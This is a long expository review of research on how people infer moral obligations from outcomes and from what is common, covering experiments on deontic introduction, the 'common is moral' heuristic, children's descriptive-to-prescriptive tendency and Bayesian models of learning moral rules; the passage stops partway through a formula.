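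In *Good and Ought in Argumentation*, Soria-Ruiz, Maldonado and Stojanovic (2022) tested whether people think it makes sense to argue from "good" to "ought" and from "ought" to "good". The arguments were about the pandemic. One went from the premise that wearing a mask in public is good for preventing the spread of COVID-19 to the conclusion that you ought to wear one for that purpose. The 33 participants who passed the control questions mostly said that both kinds of argument made sense, but they accepted the step from "good" to "ought" more readily.

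The difference came mainly from premises participants were unsure about. When they believed the premise, they accepted nearly every argument in either direction, so they may have been judging the claims about masks and hand-washing as much as the reasoning.

Soria-Ruiz and colleagues also discuss actions that are good but not required. If your friend is ill, you may have a duty to help clean her flat. Baking her a cake as well would be even better, but nobody would say that you must. The last step of the model, called "bridging", therefore still needs an account of when a good action becomes obligatory.

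### Separating outcomes from duties

Psychologists who study moral judgment usually distinguish utilitarian judgments, which compare the consequences of the available actions, from deontological judgments, which apply a duty or right that the person already accepts. For example, someone might make the utilitarian judgment that a tram driver should turn because five deaths are worse than one, or the deontological judgment that he must not turn because killing is wrong. The similar word "deontic" covers both kinds, since either can end in "should".

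According to Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, deontological judgments come from fast, emotional processes and utilitarian ones from slow, effortful reasoning. The evidence for this is mixed. In *Utilitarian Moral Judgment Exclusively Coheres with Inference from Is to Ought*, Elqayam, Wilkinson and colleagues (2017) take no position on the theory, but propose that people generate a new norm when they judge by consequences and reuse an old one when they judge by duty. If so, information that blocks deontic introduction (inferring an "ought" from an "is") should change utilitarian judgments but have little effect on deontological ones.

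Trolley problems are badly suited to testing how people infer duties from consequences. A participant who picks one answer rejects the other, and the deontological answer is usually to do nothing, which people tend to prefer anyway. Elqayam and colleagues therefore wrote stories in which both options are actions and asked about each separately.

In one story, an anthropologist called Ben is working with a religious sect in rural America. The sect's beliefs limit how much fruit and vegetables its members eat, and many have developed scurvy, a disease caused by lack of vitamin C, which gives them joint pains and bleeding gums. If Ben gets them to eat more of these foods, he will save them from the deficiency. But he could also respect their religious beliefs.

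Each participant read three stories of this kind and did four tasks on each. In one task they rated how strongly six conclusions followed, ranging from "Ben must get the sect members to eat more fruit and vegetables" to "Ben need not". In another they rated six matching conclusions about respecting the sect's beliefs. In the other two they rated how morally right each action was. All the scales ran from 1 to 7.

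Different groups read different additional facts:

- Bad outcome: the members have a rare allergy, and more fruit and vegetables would cause a life-threatening reaction.
- Conflicting norm: the anthropologists' code of practice requires them to respect the beliefs of the people they study.
- Blocked cause: the members' staple shellfish stops the body from absorbing vitamin C, so fruit won't help.
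- Alternative cause: beef liver would also cure them, and their religion allows it.

The first experiment, with 95 people, used the allergy and the code of practice. The second, with 188, used the code again, together with the shellfish and the liver. Its control group read that fruit and vegetables were the only cure and worked quickly. (The published statistics imply that only about 160 of the 188 are in the main analysis of moral rightness.)

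The table gives the size of the difference in how the added facts changed the ratings of the two actions, which is the effect that matters for the theory. The size is given as partial eta squared, the share of the variation that this effect explains after setting the other effects aside. For the conclusions, the analysis also accounted for the word each one contained, such as "must" or "may".

| Added fact | Moral rightness | Strength of conclusions |
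|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: bad outcome | 0.101 | 0.153 |
| Experiment 1: conflicting norm | 0.040 | 0.101 |
| Experiment 2: blocked or alternative cause | 0.047 | 0.062 |
| Experiment 2: conflicting norm | 0.065 | 0.195 |

All of these were statistically significant except 0.040, which just missed significance (p = 0.054). People who read about the allergy thought it less right to get the members to eat fruit, but their ratings of respecting the members' beliefs did not differ significantly from other people's. The shellfish had the same effect but smaller, and the effect of the liver was borderline. So it mattered more whether Ben's plan would work than whether it was the only plan that would.

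The pattern has exceptions. In the second experiment, adding the shellfish significantly changed ratings of "Ben should respect the religious beliefs of the sect members" (p = 0.004), while the corresponding change for "should get the sect members to eat more fruit and vegetables" was only marginal after correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.013). The results for "should" therefore do not show the predicted selectivity. The code of practice also made respecting the beliefs seem more right in the second experiment, though not in the first. Elqayam and colleagues accept that the pattern was "not entirely pure" and suggest that the new material drew attention to the conflict between the two actions.

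They also describe participants as revising their judgments, but each person read only one version of the added facts, so the experiments compared groups and didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

The deontological ratings mostly stayed the same even when fruit wouldn't cure the scurvy. In that case Ben loses nothing by respecting the sect's beliefs, so someone weighing the two options against each other should rate respecting them more highly. Elqayam and colleagues take the stable ratings to mean that people were applying an existing norm, which doesn't depend on whether fruit cures scurvy.

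However, people may have judged each action separately, without thinking about the alternative. They could then have judged respect by its consequences too, such as not offending anyone, and neither the allergy nor the shellfish changes those consequences. To rule this out, researchers would have to directly vary the consequences of respecting the beliefs, for example by making the members indifferent to whether Ben respects their beliefs.

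The results do count against part of a rival theory. Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell think people adjust their beliefs about causes, intentions, rules and consequences until these fit with their moral verdict, and that the inputs to moral judgment are "intertwined rather than dissociated". But in these experiments the influence ran mostly in one direction. A professional duty made the helpful action seem less right, while facts about causes had little effect on how right it seemed to do one's duty.

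In the first experiment, the added facts had the least effect on conclusions with "may". In many trolley studies, participants judge only whether an action is permissible, so these studies could miss effects that a question with "must" or "should" would detect.

### Why people might have evolved to do this

Psychologists knew long before 2015 that people are good at using norms once they have them. The evidence came from a puzzle invented by Peter Wason. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, F, 6 and 4. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 6 on the other". Only about 10% of people correctly choose A and 4. But when the cards stand for drinkers in a bar (beer, Coke, age 22, age 16) and the task is to catch anyone breaking the drinking-age rule, about 75% correctly choose the beer drinker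 and the 16-year-old.

Evans and Elqayam explain where people get their rules with a theory of two minds. The "old mind", much of which we share with other animals, learns habits by repeating what has worked. The "new mind" can imagine situations that haven't happened and reason about them explicitly. They think that the new mind needs rules to turn such reasoning into action, and that deontic introduction evolved to provide them.

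If you see someone burn themselves on a hot stove, you can infer that you should not touch hot stoves, without getting burned yourself. You can then tell your children the same. People can also make rules for situations that none of their ancestors faced, such as how to behave on social media.

The account is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. A useful ability need not have its own evolutionary origin. People who can talk, understand causes and pursue goals might need no further ability to work out what they should do. Evans and Elqayam themselves reject Leda Cosmides's view that we reason well about norms because we have specialized innate mechanisms, such as one for detecting people who take a benefit without meeting the conditions for it. They expect at least some of the mental processes behind deontic introduction to be universal, but wrote in 2018 that nobody had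 yet studied it across cultures.

Evans and Elqayam also call it "entirely rational" to form norms in this way, meaning that it helps people achieve their goals. Elqayam and Over (2016), in *From Is to Ought*, describe the underlying view, which measures rationality by success in reaching personal goals and leaves other standards out of psychology. By that measure, the poisoner who concludes that he should use a larger dose is also reasoning well. Calling the reasoning rational therefore does not justify the moral conclusions people reach, and Elqayam and colleagues (2017) say that drawing an ethical lesson from their results would itself be an is–ought fallacy.

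### Values hidden in the premises

A philosopher might object that these people don't derive an "ought" from an "is", because their premises contain values from the start. Evans and Elqayam largely agree. They say that a utility conditional is partly descriptive, because it links an action to an outcome, and partly evaluative, because the outcome matters to someone. They allow that the inference might for that reason be "arguably valid".

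The statement that Sue's danger of catching malaria will fall if she takes the pills is only a factual claim, which a doctor could confirm without thinking it good or bad. The reader adds the value judgment that less danger is good.

This judgment might mean that Sue wants to avoid malaria, which is another fact. The argument then has the same gap as Black's about the chess move. Or it might mean that avoiding malaria really is good, in which case the reader has supplied a normative premise. Neither reading threatens Hume's law. Schurz (2014), in *Cognitive success*, similarly divides consequentialist ethical theories into those that start from ethically valuable outcomes and those that start from people's actual goals.

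*Rational decision making in medicine* applies deontic introduction to doctors, who have to combine evidence with goals and values to reach a yes-or-no decision. The paper treats evidence and values separately, which is sensible because two patients with the same test results may reasonably want different things from treatment.

Adding the evaluation as a premise doesn't make the argument valid, because a good outcome doesn't make every means to it good. The argument also needs a premise like "normally, one should do what brings about a good outcome". Quintelier and Zijlstra mention Schurz's suggestion that defeasible norms of this kind might be plausible bridge premises in ethics. The word "normally" would also fit the way people abandon their conclusions when they hear about fake pills or allergies.

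The objection is correct about logic, but psychologists still have to explain how participants who read only the description supplied the value judgment and the duty themselves. Deontic introduction is a reasonable account of how they got from "good" to "should". It explains much less about why they thought the outcome was good, and someone who didn't care whether the five men on the track lived would never begin the inference.

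### Duties that don't come from outcomes

A hard case for any theory based on outcomes is a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy young man for his organs. On such a theory, the value of saving the patients should pass to the killing, and people should conclude that the surgeon ought to do it. Thomson found that they conclude he ought not to.

Elqayam and colleagues can reply that a norm against killing blocks the last step, as the anthropologists' code does in Ben's story. But that norm has to come from outside the model, which doesn't explain why the norm blocks the step for the surgeon but not for the tram driver, who also kills one person to save five. They say only that the story brings an existing norm to mind, and that the strength of a deontological judgment should depend on how strongly the story does this.

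Promises raise the same difficulty. Most people would say that Jones should pay Smith the five dollars he promised, even if Smith is rich and will hardly notice. They don't seem to infer this duty from the consequences of paying.

People may have invented some of these norms long ago by noticing what happened without them. Evans and Elqayam stress that rules, unlike habits, can pass from one person to another. Someone who learns from her parents that she must keep her promises doesn't have to repeat the reasoning that first led to the rule, and she may never learn what it was. Children can even pick up a rule by watching others, without anyone telling them that it is a rule or what good it does.

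## How people infer what is right from what is common

Three-year-olds who have watched an adult do something may protest when a puppet does it differently, as if the puppet had broken a rule, with remarks like "No, it does not go like this!" The example comes from *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023), a review of how people learn social rules.

Deontic introduction starts from consequences, as when we infer that Sue should take the malaria pills because they will protect her. The child's inference does not, since a child can object to the puppet without thinking that anything good or bad depends on what it does. Older children and adults make a similar inference from what most people do.

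### What people do and what they approve of

Descriptive norms are what people in a group commonly do, and injunctive norms are what they approve or disapprove of. *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both with a library, where most people speak quietly and most approve of it. The two kinds of norm don't always match. For example, many people approve of sustainable consumption but think that few people practise it.

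Both kinds of norm are facts about a group, but psychologists don't always treat them that way. Some call injunctive norms "norms of ought", and Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015) define them as what one is morally obligated to do. Yet "most people here approve of tipping" is only a report of a norm. We therefore need to separate three claims:

1. Most people here do it.
2. Most people here approve of it.
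3. It is right.

Someone who infers claim 2 from claim 1 infers one fact from another, usually with good grounds, since people don't often make a habit of what their neighbours condemn. They draw a moral conclusion only if they go on to infer claim 3. Researchers often measure the inference to claim 2 but describe it as a step from "is" to "ought".

Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas used the implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair one concept with another, and found that people strongly associate "common" with "moral". Participants also inferred how much people approve of a behavior from how common it is, and vice versa, and they tended to confuse the two when recalling what they had read. A language model that learns from human text also has to distinguish what people usually do from what they think is right.

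### Hibbles and Glerks

A child who says that boys shouldn't play with dolls may be repeating what a parent said. To avoid this problem, Steven Roberts, Susan Gelman and Arnold Ho invented two groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who ate different food, listened to different music and played different games. They then showed participants an individual who didn't conform, such as a Hibble playing with the toys that Glerks usually play with.

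According to the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*, children aged 4 to 13 thought it was bad for a member of one fictional group, the Hibbles, to behave like a member of another, the Glerks. The tendency declined with age, and adults didn't share it. In BOLD's *Children are little conformists by nature*, Roberts says the children gave reasons like "Hibbles are not supposed to play with that!", although nobody had mentioned what Hibbles were supposed to do. Roberts calls this the descriptive-to-prescriptive tendency. Children were even somewhat accepting of a member who did something bad, such as stomping on animals, if the group typically did it.

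Culture seems to affect this tendency as well as age. *Children's descriptive-to-prescriptive tendency replicates (and varies) cross-culturally* describes the same experiment with children aged 4 to 13 and adults aged 18 to 40 in mainland China. The Chinese children also showed the tendency, with some differences from the American results. Roberts writes in the BOLD article that children from cultures that emphasize individuality and self-expression are more accepting of non-conformity. The American adults may therefore have learned a moral view, that people are entitled to their own taste in music, rather than just becoming better at reasoning.

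The children were also less negative when the experimenters said "this one listens to this kind of music" about each character instead of "Hibbles listen to this kind of music". Roberts takes this to show that thinking about individuals makes children more tolerant. But the wording might also matter because adults often teach rules with general statements of fact, such as "we don't hit" or "big girls don't cry". A child who hears an adult say what Hibbles do might reasonably suspect that it is a rule.

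The tendency isn't limited to social groups. In *Categories convey prescriptive information across domains and development*, 747 people, who were either adults or children aged 4 to 9, judged invented animals as well as invented groups of people. The children said it was wrong for an animal to behave unlike others of its kind. They may not have meant "wrong" in a moral sense. Most of us would think something was wrong with a dog that never barked, but we wouldn't blame the dog. (We wouldn't think anything was wrong with a dog that had no collar, although plenty of dogs wear one, so being common isn't always enough.)

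Heyes uses findings like these to argue against the theory that people are born with a mechanism specialized for learning social rules. Such a mechanism should respond to signs of approval and disapproval. How common a behavior is might influence the judgments of small children, or of adults who have to answer quickly, but it shouldn't keep influencing people's judgments throughout life. Heyes thinks people learn norms with general-purpose abilities and culturally learned ways of thinking. The findings count against an inborn mechanism that responds only to approval and disapproval, but they would fit reasonably well with one that also uses frequency as a clue.

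### Selfishness when everyone is selfish

In a public goods game, each player receives some money and chooses how much to keep and how much to invest for the group's benefit. *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* (Lindström, Jangard and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments that varied how common altruistic and selfish choices were. After each round, participants judged whether the choices were morally right and whether the players deserved to lose money for them.

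Participants thought altruism was better than selfishness, but they judged both to be more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when most players behaved that way. Lindström and colleagues call this mental rule of thumb the "common is moral" heuristic. Participants were also quicker to judge common behaviour than rare behaviour.

They then simulated a population of people who all used the heuristic. The simulated norms were stable but could also change suddenly, as real moral norms sometimes do. For example, while most people share, sharing seems right, and an occasional selfish person changes nobody's mind. But if enough people stop sharing, the heuristic might make selfishness seem acceptable, leading others to stop too. The simulation shows that the heuristic is enough to produce this pattern, but not whether it explains any particular change, such as the end of duelling, since new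 laws or better arguments might have the same effect.

Andreas Olsson, who led the research, says in Karolinska Institutet's *Behaviour is considered more moral the more common it is* (2017) that the idea behind such judgments rests on "flawed logic that confuses facts with moral values". That is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks that whatever is common must be right, but the game is an awkward example of the mistake. A player who keeps his money takes advantage of the others only if they contribute. If nobody else does, by contributing he would mostly be giving money to people who won't do the same for him. Participants could therefore have judged him less harshly in that case because he wasn't taking advantage of anyone. The same goes for someone who avoids tax in a country where hardly anybody pays it.

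The association also appears outside the laboratory. Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues (2021), in *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people*, analysed survey answers from more than 35,000 people in 31 countries, who rated eight questionable behaviours, including cheating on taxes and having casual sex. People tended to see a behaviour as more justified if they thought it was more common. The association was somewhat stronger among less religious people, as the researchers had predicted, reasoning that religious people can take their morals from religious authorities. But a survey can't show that commonness causes approval. People who see nothing wrong with casual sex may have more friends who practise it, or may assume that others think as they do.

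### Whose opinion changes

Deutchman and colleagues tested whether people change their minds about a behaviour when they learn how common it is. Participants read short stories about behaviour such as cheating on a test and rated it on 100-point scales. After answering some trivia questions, they read the stories again, this time learning that either 20% or 80% of the people in them were doing it, and rated the behaviour again.

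Six studies included 2,671 Americans and others on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The first was a pilot that did not collect ratings beforehand, so the results on how people changed their minds come from the other five. The main analysis covers only bad or mildly disreputable behaviour, because participants had already rated the good behaviour close to the top of the scale. The table gives the average change in standard deviations.

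| Question | Change after reading "80%" | Change after reading "20%" |
|---|---|---|
| Would most people approve? | +0.81 | −0.16 |
| How moral do other people think it is? | +0.47 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| How moral do you think it is? | +0.01 (not significant) | −0.08 |
| How likely would you be to do it? | +0.08 | −0.12 |

People who read that most students in a story cheated became much more likely to think that people approve of cheating, but hardly changed their own opinion of it. Between people who read "80%" and those who read "20%", the changes in ratings of what others approve of, or think one should do, differed by 24 to 30 points out of 100, depending on the study. The changes in their own moral judgments differed by 1 to 6 points.

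So participants mostly changed their beliefs about what other people approve of (claim 2), not about what is right (claim 3), although the paper's title mentions "moral beliefs". They had learned one fact about a group and inferred another from it.

Lindström and colleagues did find that frequency affects people's own moral judgments, as did Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas. The results may differ because most people made up their minds about cheating on tests long ago, whereas few have a settled opinion about how much to contribute in an unfamiliar game. Deutchman's participants also answered every question twice, and people may not like to contradict a moral opinion they gave a few minutes earlier. They would have no such reason to stick to an estimate of what other people think after learning more about them.

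Deutchman and colleagues see a paradox here, because participants apparently expected other people's moral judgments to be more easily swayed than their own turned out to be. But participants may not have thought anyone was swayed. If four out of five people in an office steal food from the fridge, the obvious explanation is that those four never thought it was very wrong.

### Moral and conventional rules

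Psychologists who study moral development distinguish moral rules, such as a ban on bullying, from conventional ones, such as a requirement that pupils wear a uniform. People tend to see breaches of convention as less serious and less deserving of punishment, and they think moral rules are objective and harder to change. A common test is to ask a child whether breaking a rule would be all right if the teacher allowed it. A teacher can abolish the uniform, but hitting a classmate would still be wrong if she permitted it.

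Young children don't always distinguish moral rules from conventions. In *No Fair!*, a study of how children judge the sharing of rewards, most four-year-olds said an act would still not be okay if the teacher allowed it. About 70% said so of moral violations, 68% of unequal sharing and 64% of breaches of convention, and these differences were too small to be reliable. Children who think even a teacher can't suspend a convention might well object to a Hibble with the wrong toy.

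Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher who studies social norms, argues that people follow a social norm only if others follow it and expect them to do the same, but follow moral norms, such as norms against harming people, whatever others do. If that is right, news about what most people do should affect judgments about conventions more than judgments about harm.

To test this, Deutchman and colleagues compared several kinds of behaviour:

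- breaking a convention, such as talking in a library
- acting unfairly, such as cheating on a test
- causing harm, such as stealing a co-worker's lunch
- following an unusual preference, such as wearing socks with sandals

Stealing is unfair as well as harmful, so the last study added two other kinds of harm: mocking someone to their face and starting a nasty rumour.

Reading "80%" rather than "20%" raised participants' ratings of whether most people would approve by 24 points or more. This effect was only about 6 points larger for conventions than for harm, and about 3 points larger for unfairness than for harm. Participants readily inferred that people who commonly do harm approve of it, which is a reasonable inference.

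The gaps in participants' own moral judgments were about the same size, 6 points and 3 points, but they matter much more here because the total effect was so small. Participants judged unfairness and breaches of convention a little more leniently after reading that most people did these things, and a little more harshly after reading that few did. They judged harmful behaviour slightly more harshly after reading either number, even when it was 80%.

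This is roughly what the distinction between moral and conventional rules predicts. Staying quiet in a library does little good when everyone else is talking, but stealing a colleague's lunch leaves them hungry however many other people steal. Philosophers and psychologists usually count fairness as part of morality, but participants treated it more like convention, and ideas of fairness vary a great deal between cultures. Perhaps that is because what counts as a fair share often depends on what others take.

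The results for preferences fit Bicchieri's account less well. She holds that personal preferences, like moral norms, don't depend on what others do. But when participants estimated what most people would approve of, frequency affected their answers about as much for preferences as for fairness.

### Why common things seem right

Red roses are a typical gift on Valentine's Day. Most people would probably explain this by saying that roses are beautiful. Tworek and Cimpian (2016) say the reason is that businesses needed a flower they could import in bulk from countries with mild weather in February. They argue that people rely too much on the inherent features of things when explaining regularities, and too little on history or circumstance, because inherent features come to mind first. If people give roses because roses are beautiful, it seems the custom could hardly have been different, and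 it is then easy to conclude that people ought to follow it.

Tworek and Cimpian tested this in five studies with 629 adults and children. In the first, 122 adults read factual passages about American habits, such as eating pizza and driving to work, and said whether it was good, or should be the case, that so many people did these things. They also rated explanations such as "we drink orange juice at breakfast because the citrus aroma is refreshing." People who liked these explanations were more likely to approve of the habits (r = 0.30, where 0 is no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Differences in education, intelligence, political views and belief in a just world didn't account for the correlation.

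In the second study, with 112 adults, the correlation between explanations and approval held for typical behaviour, like giving roses, but not for atypical behaviour, like giving sweaters. A repeat with 168 people found the same difference. The difference didn't appear in another study, where the contrast between common and rare behaviour was weaker. Among 80 children aged 4 to 7, the correlation was stronger than in adults (r = 0.45).

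The last two studies changed the explanations. In one, some of the 267 adults filled in a fake questionnaire full of strongly worded claims that customs were due to advertising or historical accident. Their approval of American habits averaged 5.45 on the nine-point scale, compared with 5.78 for adults who read no such claims. In the other, 48 children heard either that brides wear white because white is really bright or that they wear it because an important queen once did and everyone copied her. Approval of customs like this averaged 0.74 out of 1 after the first kind of explanation and 0.66 after the historical kind.

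These effects are small (d = 0.27 for the adults and 0.36 for the children), so the bias can explain only part of why people infer what is right from what is common. Tworek and Cimpian acknowledge that the questionnaire may also have made adults more sceptical of their first thoughts in general. The children's study avoids that problem, but an explanation such as "Roses are beautiful" is itself a reason to give roses. A child who hears it and approves of the custom may be responding to the benefit it mentions rather than to how common the custom is, much as Sue's readers respond to the benefit of the pills.

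Adam Bear, a psychologist, and Joshua Knobe, a philosopher, argue that people's idea of what is normal blends the average with the ideal. If you believe that the average person watches four hours of television a day and that two would be ideal, you will probably call something in between normal. Heyes describes an experiment in which adults saw fictional hunting tools called "stagnars" of various lengths and learned how good each one was for hunting. Their idea of a normal stagnar depended both on the lengths they had seen and on which lengths worked well.

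If Bear and Knobe are right that people's idea of "normal" blends what is common with what is good, then saying "it's normal to fiddle your expenses" already partly excuses it. Someone who concludes from this that fiddling is acceptable has started from a premise that contains an evaluation, as people do when they reason from "rude" or "cruel". But Deutchman's participants read only percentages, and Lindström's saw only what players chose. The blend can explain their judgments only if they first turned those frequencies into a thought about what was normal.

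A more charitable explanation is that commonness is decent evidence of what a group has found to work. Tworek and Cimpian cite the US chief justice's 2015 dissent from the Supreme Court ruling that recognized a right to same-sex marriage. He pointed out that marriage between men and women had existed for millennia among peoples as different as the Aztecs and the Han Chinese. He could have meant that whatever is typical is good, but they note that he could also have been arguing in the spirit of Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician, who valued institutions that had proved themselves over time. Roberts makes a related point about children, who are more likely to be accepted and get chances to learn if they do as their group does.

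Tworek and Cimpian's experiments don't refute this explanation. If people treat a custom's popularity as evidence of its merits, they should become less confident in those merits when they hear that everyone was copying a queen. The children did, which was sensible. People would be biased if, given no explanation for a custom, they assumed it had merits more often than is warranted.

### When the inference is a mistake

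Suppose a traveller notices that nobody in a village swims in the river. She would be wise to stay out too, because people who live beside a river usually know whether it is dangerous. She would lose this reason if she learned that the villagers avoid the water only because of a legend. Her inference relies on the bridge premise that she should avoid danger.

The prevalence of a practice is good evidence that it is right only if the people who follow it can see its results and would change it if the results were bad. Tworek and Cimpian point out that slavery and child labour were common through much of history. Slaveholders could see the results of slavery, but other people suffered them, so its long survival was evidence only that it suited slaveholders. Prevalence is also weak evidence when everyone copies the practice from everyone else, since a million imitators may know no more than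 the first person did.

Sometimes a practice is right partly because it is common. In a country where everybody drives on the left, you ought to drive on the left because everybody else does. The duty comes from the rule that one ought not to endanger people, which holds whatever the local habits are, and the fact that the other cars are on the left. Many conventions work like this. The same reasoning fails for mocking a colleague, because she is no less hurt if everyone else in the office mocks her too.

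By these standards, many participants in these experiments reasoned fairly well. They inferred approval from behaviour, they were more lenient towards selfish players when the other players were selfish too, and most didn't think harm was more acceptable because it was common. The children made the clearest mistake when they thought it was bad for a Hibble to like different music from other Hibbles.

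We can't learn much from these experiments about the moral beliefs people hold most strongly, because the behaviour in them was mild. The worst acts that Deutchman's participants judged were things like stealing a lunch and spreading a nasty rumour, and Tworek and Cimpian deliberately chose subjects outside morality, like pizza. Nobody asked participants whether torture would be acceptable if 80% of people practised it. They would presumably have said no, but they had lived all their lives among people who condemn torture, and one sentence about strangers in a story is a weak influence by comparison.

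For the same reason, commonness may have played a large part in how people acquired their own moral judgments, even though those judgments changed only slightly in the experiments. Someone who grew up in a slaveholding society saw slavery every day, heard respectable people defend it and may have lived off its profits. An experimenter can vary a percentage in a story, but can't raise people in two slaveholding societies that differ only in how common slavery is.

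## Computational models of how people learn and apply moral rules

Computational models let researchers simulate societies they could never create and write down, step by step, how they think someone gets from what she observes to a moral rule. Such a model takes in information, follows fixed instructions and produces an output, such as the probability that people will call an act wrong. Because the computer only follows its instructions, any value the model relies on must be in those instructions or in the data, where other people can find it.

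### Learning how far a rule reaches

A girl whose mother tells her off for breaking a promise could conclude that she must not break her own promises, or that she must prevent anyone from breaking a promise. People learn the narrower version of most rules, although parents seldom explain the difference.

Mikhail and other nativists think people are born with distinctions like this one. The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks children can learn them from evidence. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues explain this learning as Bayesian inference in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016). The learner weighs each hypothesis by how likely it seemed at the start and how well it predicted what she observed.

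Suppose the narrow rule covers 4 possible violations, and the wide rule covers those 4 and 8 more. The mother mentions three violations, picking at random each time from whatever the rule covers, and all three are among the 4 that both rules forbid. Under each rule, the probability of this evidence is:

Narrow rule: (1/4)³ = 1/64

Wide rule: (1/12)³ = 1/1,728

The evidence therefore favours the narrow rule by 1,728 to 64, or 27 to 1. Both rules fit all three examples, but if the wide rule were correct, it would be a strange coincidence that none of the other 8 violations came up. Statisticians call this the size principle. If the girl first thought the two rules equally likely, she should now be about 96% confident of the narrow one. Even if she first thought the wide rule nine times as likely, she should now favour the narrow one by 3 to 1.

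The calculation assumes that the mother picks at random, but real parents don't. They mostly comment on what the child has just done, because they want to change it, and they would do this whichever rule they had in mind. A child who realized this would learn much less from never hearing about failures to prevent something. This seems a serious gap in the argument that the inference is rational, though children may well make the inference anyway.

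Adults make this inference in experiments. According to the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), participants who learned a rule from examples of someone causing an outcome applied it to other ways of causing an outcome, but not to someone who failed to prevent one. They needed only a single example, which in the calculation above favours the narrow rule by only 3 to 1, so they probably expected a narrow rule before they saw any evidence.

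Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people also learn to expect a new rule to prohibit only acts, because most of the rules they meet are about what people do. Participants who had learned three rules that prohibited both causing an outcome and allowing it were more likely to read a new rule the same way than participants who had learned only one such rule or three rules about acts. Experience can therefore change the expectation, although this doesn't show that people start life without it.

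*Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) tested the size principle more directly with an island of about 100 Hibbles and Glerks, the invented groups from Roberts's experiments. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. The 480 adult participants saw four ribbon-wearers from one group, each labelled "This is against the rule", and then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule. The violators' group's share of the island's population varied between participants.

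| Violators' group, as a share of the island | Chance that the rule covers both groups, by the size principle | Judgments that the other group was breaking it too |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% | 28% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% |

The middle column repeats the calculation above for four violations, starting from even odds. Participants' judgments moved in the predicted direction but by much less than predicted, and people applied the rule to everyone far more often than the evidence justified. Partington and colleagues found the same inclusive bias when they compared the answers with an unbiased Bayesian model. In a second study, with 120 children, those aged 7 and 8 based their judgments on the proportions, while those aged 5 and 6 mostly applied the rule to everyone regardless of the proportions.

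In all these experiments, someone tells the learner which acts break the rule, and the learner infers how widely the rule applies. The model doesn't explain how anyone first came to think that wearing ribbons was wrong. *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May 2023) makes a similar objection to Nichols's book, which extends the account to other features of morality, such as the belief that whatever no rule forbids is permitted. May points out that the evidence is mainly what parents or society treat as violations, "which isn't necessarily a good guide to ethics". For example, a child whose parents condemn interracial marriage could learn that rule through sound statistical inference.

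May also doubts that this kind of learning explains how Americans changed their minds about gay people. Attitudes shifted in every age group, so the change didn't come mainly from parents teaching the next generation a wider rule. May thinks that more often, people found out that someone they already loved was gay and couldn't reconcile their love with their opinions about gay people.

### Learning whose interests count

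*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) models a person's morality as a set of weights on six relationships: being oneself, being family, belonging to the same group, being a person at all, having a history of mutual help, and belonging to the same wider community of cooperative people. Someone's welfare counts more to me the more of these relationships we have and the more weight I give those relationships.

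Suppose Ann gives family a weight of 0.5 and people in general 0.2. Her brother belongs to both groups, so she weights his welfare at 0.7 and a stranger's at 0.2. If she can help only one of them, she will usually help her brother unless the stranger would gain more than three and a half times as much.

An observer can work backwards from Ann's choices to her weights, again by Bayesian inference. If the observer also assumes that people in the same group have similar weights, a few choices reveal something about people she has never met. But so far she has learned only what other people value, which is a descriptive matter. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add two "meta-values" that determine what she comes to value herself:

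- She moves her weights towards those of the people she values, starting with whoever brought her up.
- She adjusts her weights to fit her feelings about particular people.

The paper's example of the second is Huckleberry Finn, who grows fond of Jim, a runaway slave. Huck's morality gives Jim little weight, which conflicts with his feelings. Huck can make the two consistent by giving more weight to black people or to people in general.

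Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated societies of 20 people, divided into two groups, who at first cared mainly about their families and their own group. When a quarter of each generation became attached to someone at random, most of the weight moved to impartial concern within three generations. When people mostly became attached to those they already mixed with, the same shift took about ten generations. Without the second meta-value, hardly anything changed.

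In a simulated society that began with impartial values, new attachments within people's own groups did not make them less impartial, since someone who values everybody already values her own group. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this a "moral ratchet effect". It applies only to affection. In another simulation, a learner who came to hate one individual narrowed her concern for others. The researchers didn't compare the simulated histories with data from real societies, so the simulations show only what would happen if people learned this way.

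The first meta-value is in effect a bridge premise, since it takes the learner from "the people I value care about this" to caring about it herself. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge that it works equally well whether she admires Martin Luther King or a demagogue. They also built in the list of relationships and the assumption that other people's welfare matters.

The model also has no rules such as "do not kill", which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues leave for later work. It adds up people's welfare, so if the surgeon with five dying patients gives all six people the same weight, cutting up the healthy young man scores higher than leaving him alone.

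### Making a rule where none exists

Twenty people are on holiday beside a lake when a new fishing hook that catches far more fish comes on sale. If fewer than three of them use it, nothing bad happens. If more than seven use it, the fish will be gone by the end of the summer. John, one of the twenty, wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will use it.

In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) asked people whether it would be acceptable for John to use a certain fishing hook. Among participants who read that no one else in his community was interested in the hook, 76% said yes. Among those who read that everyone else would have liked to use it but had decided not to because they were worried about the fish, only 44% said yes. In both cases, John's using the hook would do no harm and the community had no rule against it.

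Levine and colleagues think that many people ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same, which they call universalization. The words "felt free" are important. If everyone actually became a dentist, society would collapse, but it doesn't follow that dentistry is wrong, because most people who are free to become dentists don't want to. The model therefore counts only the people who are interested in doing the act:

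P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ[U(0) − U(n)] + β))

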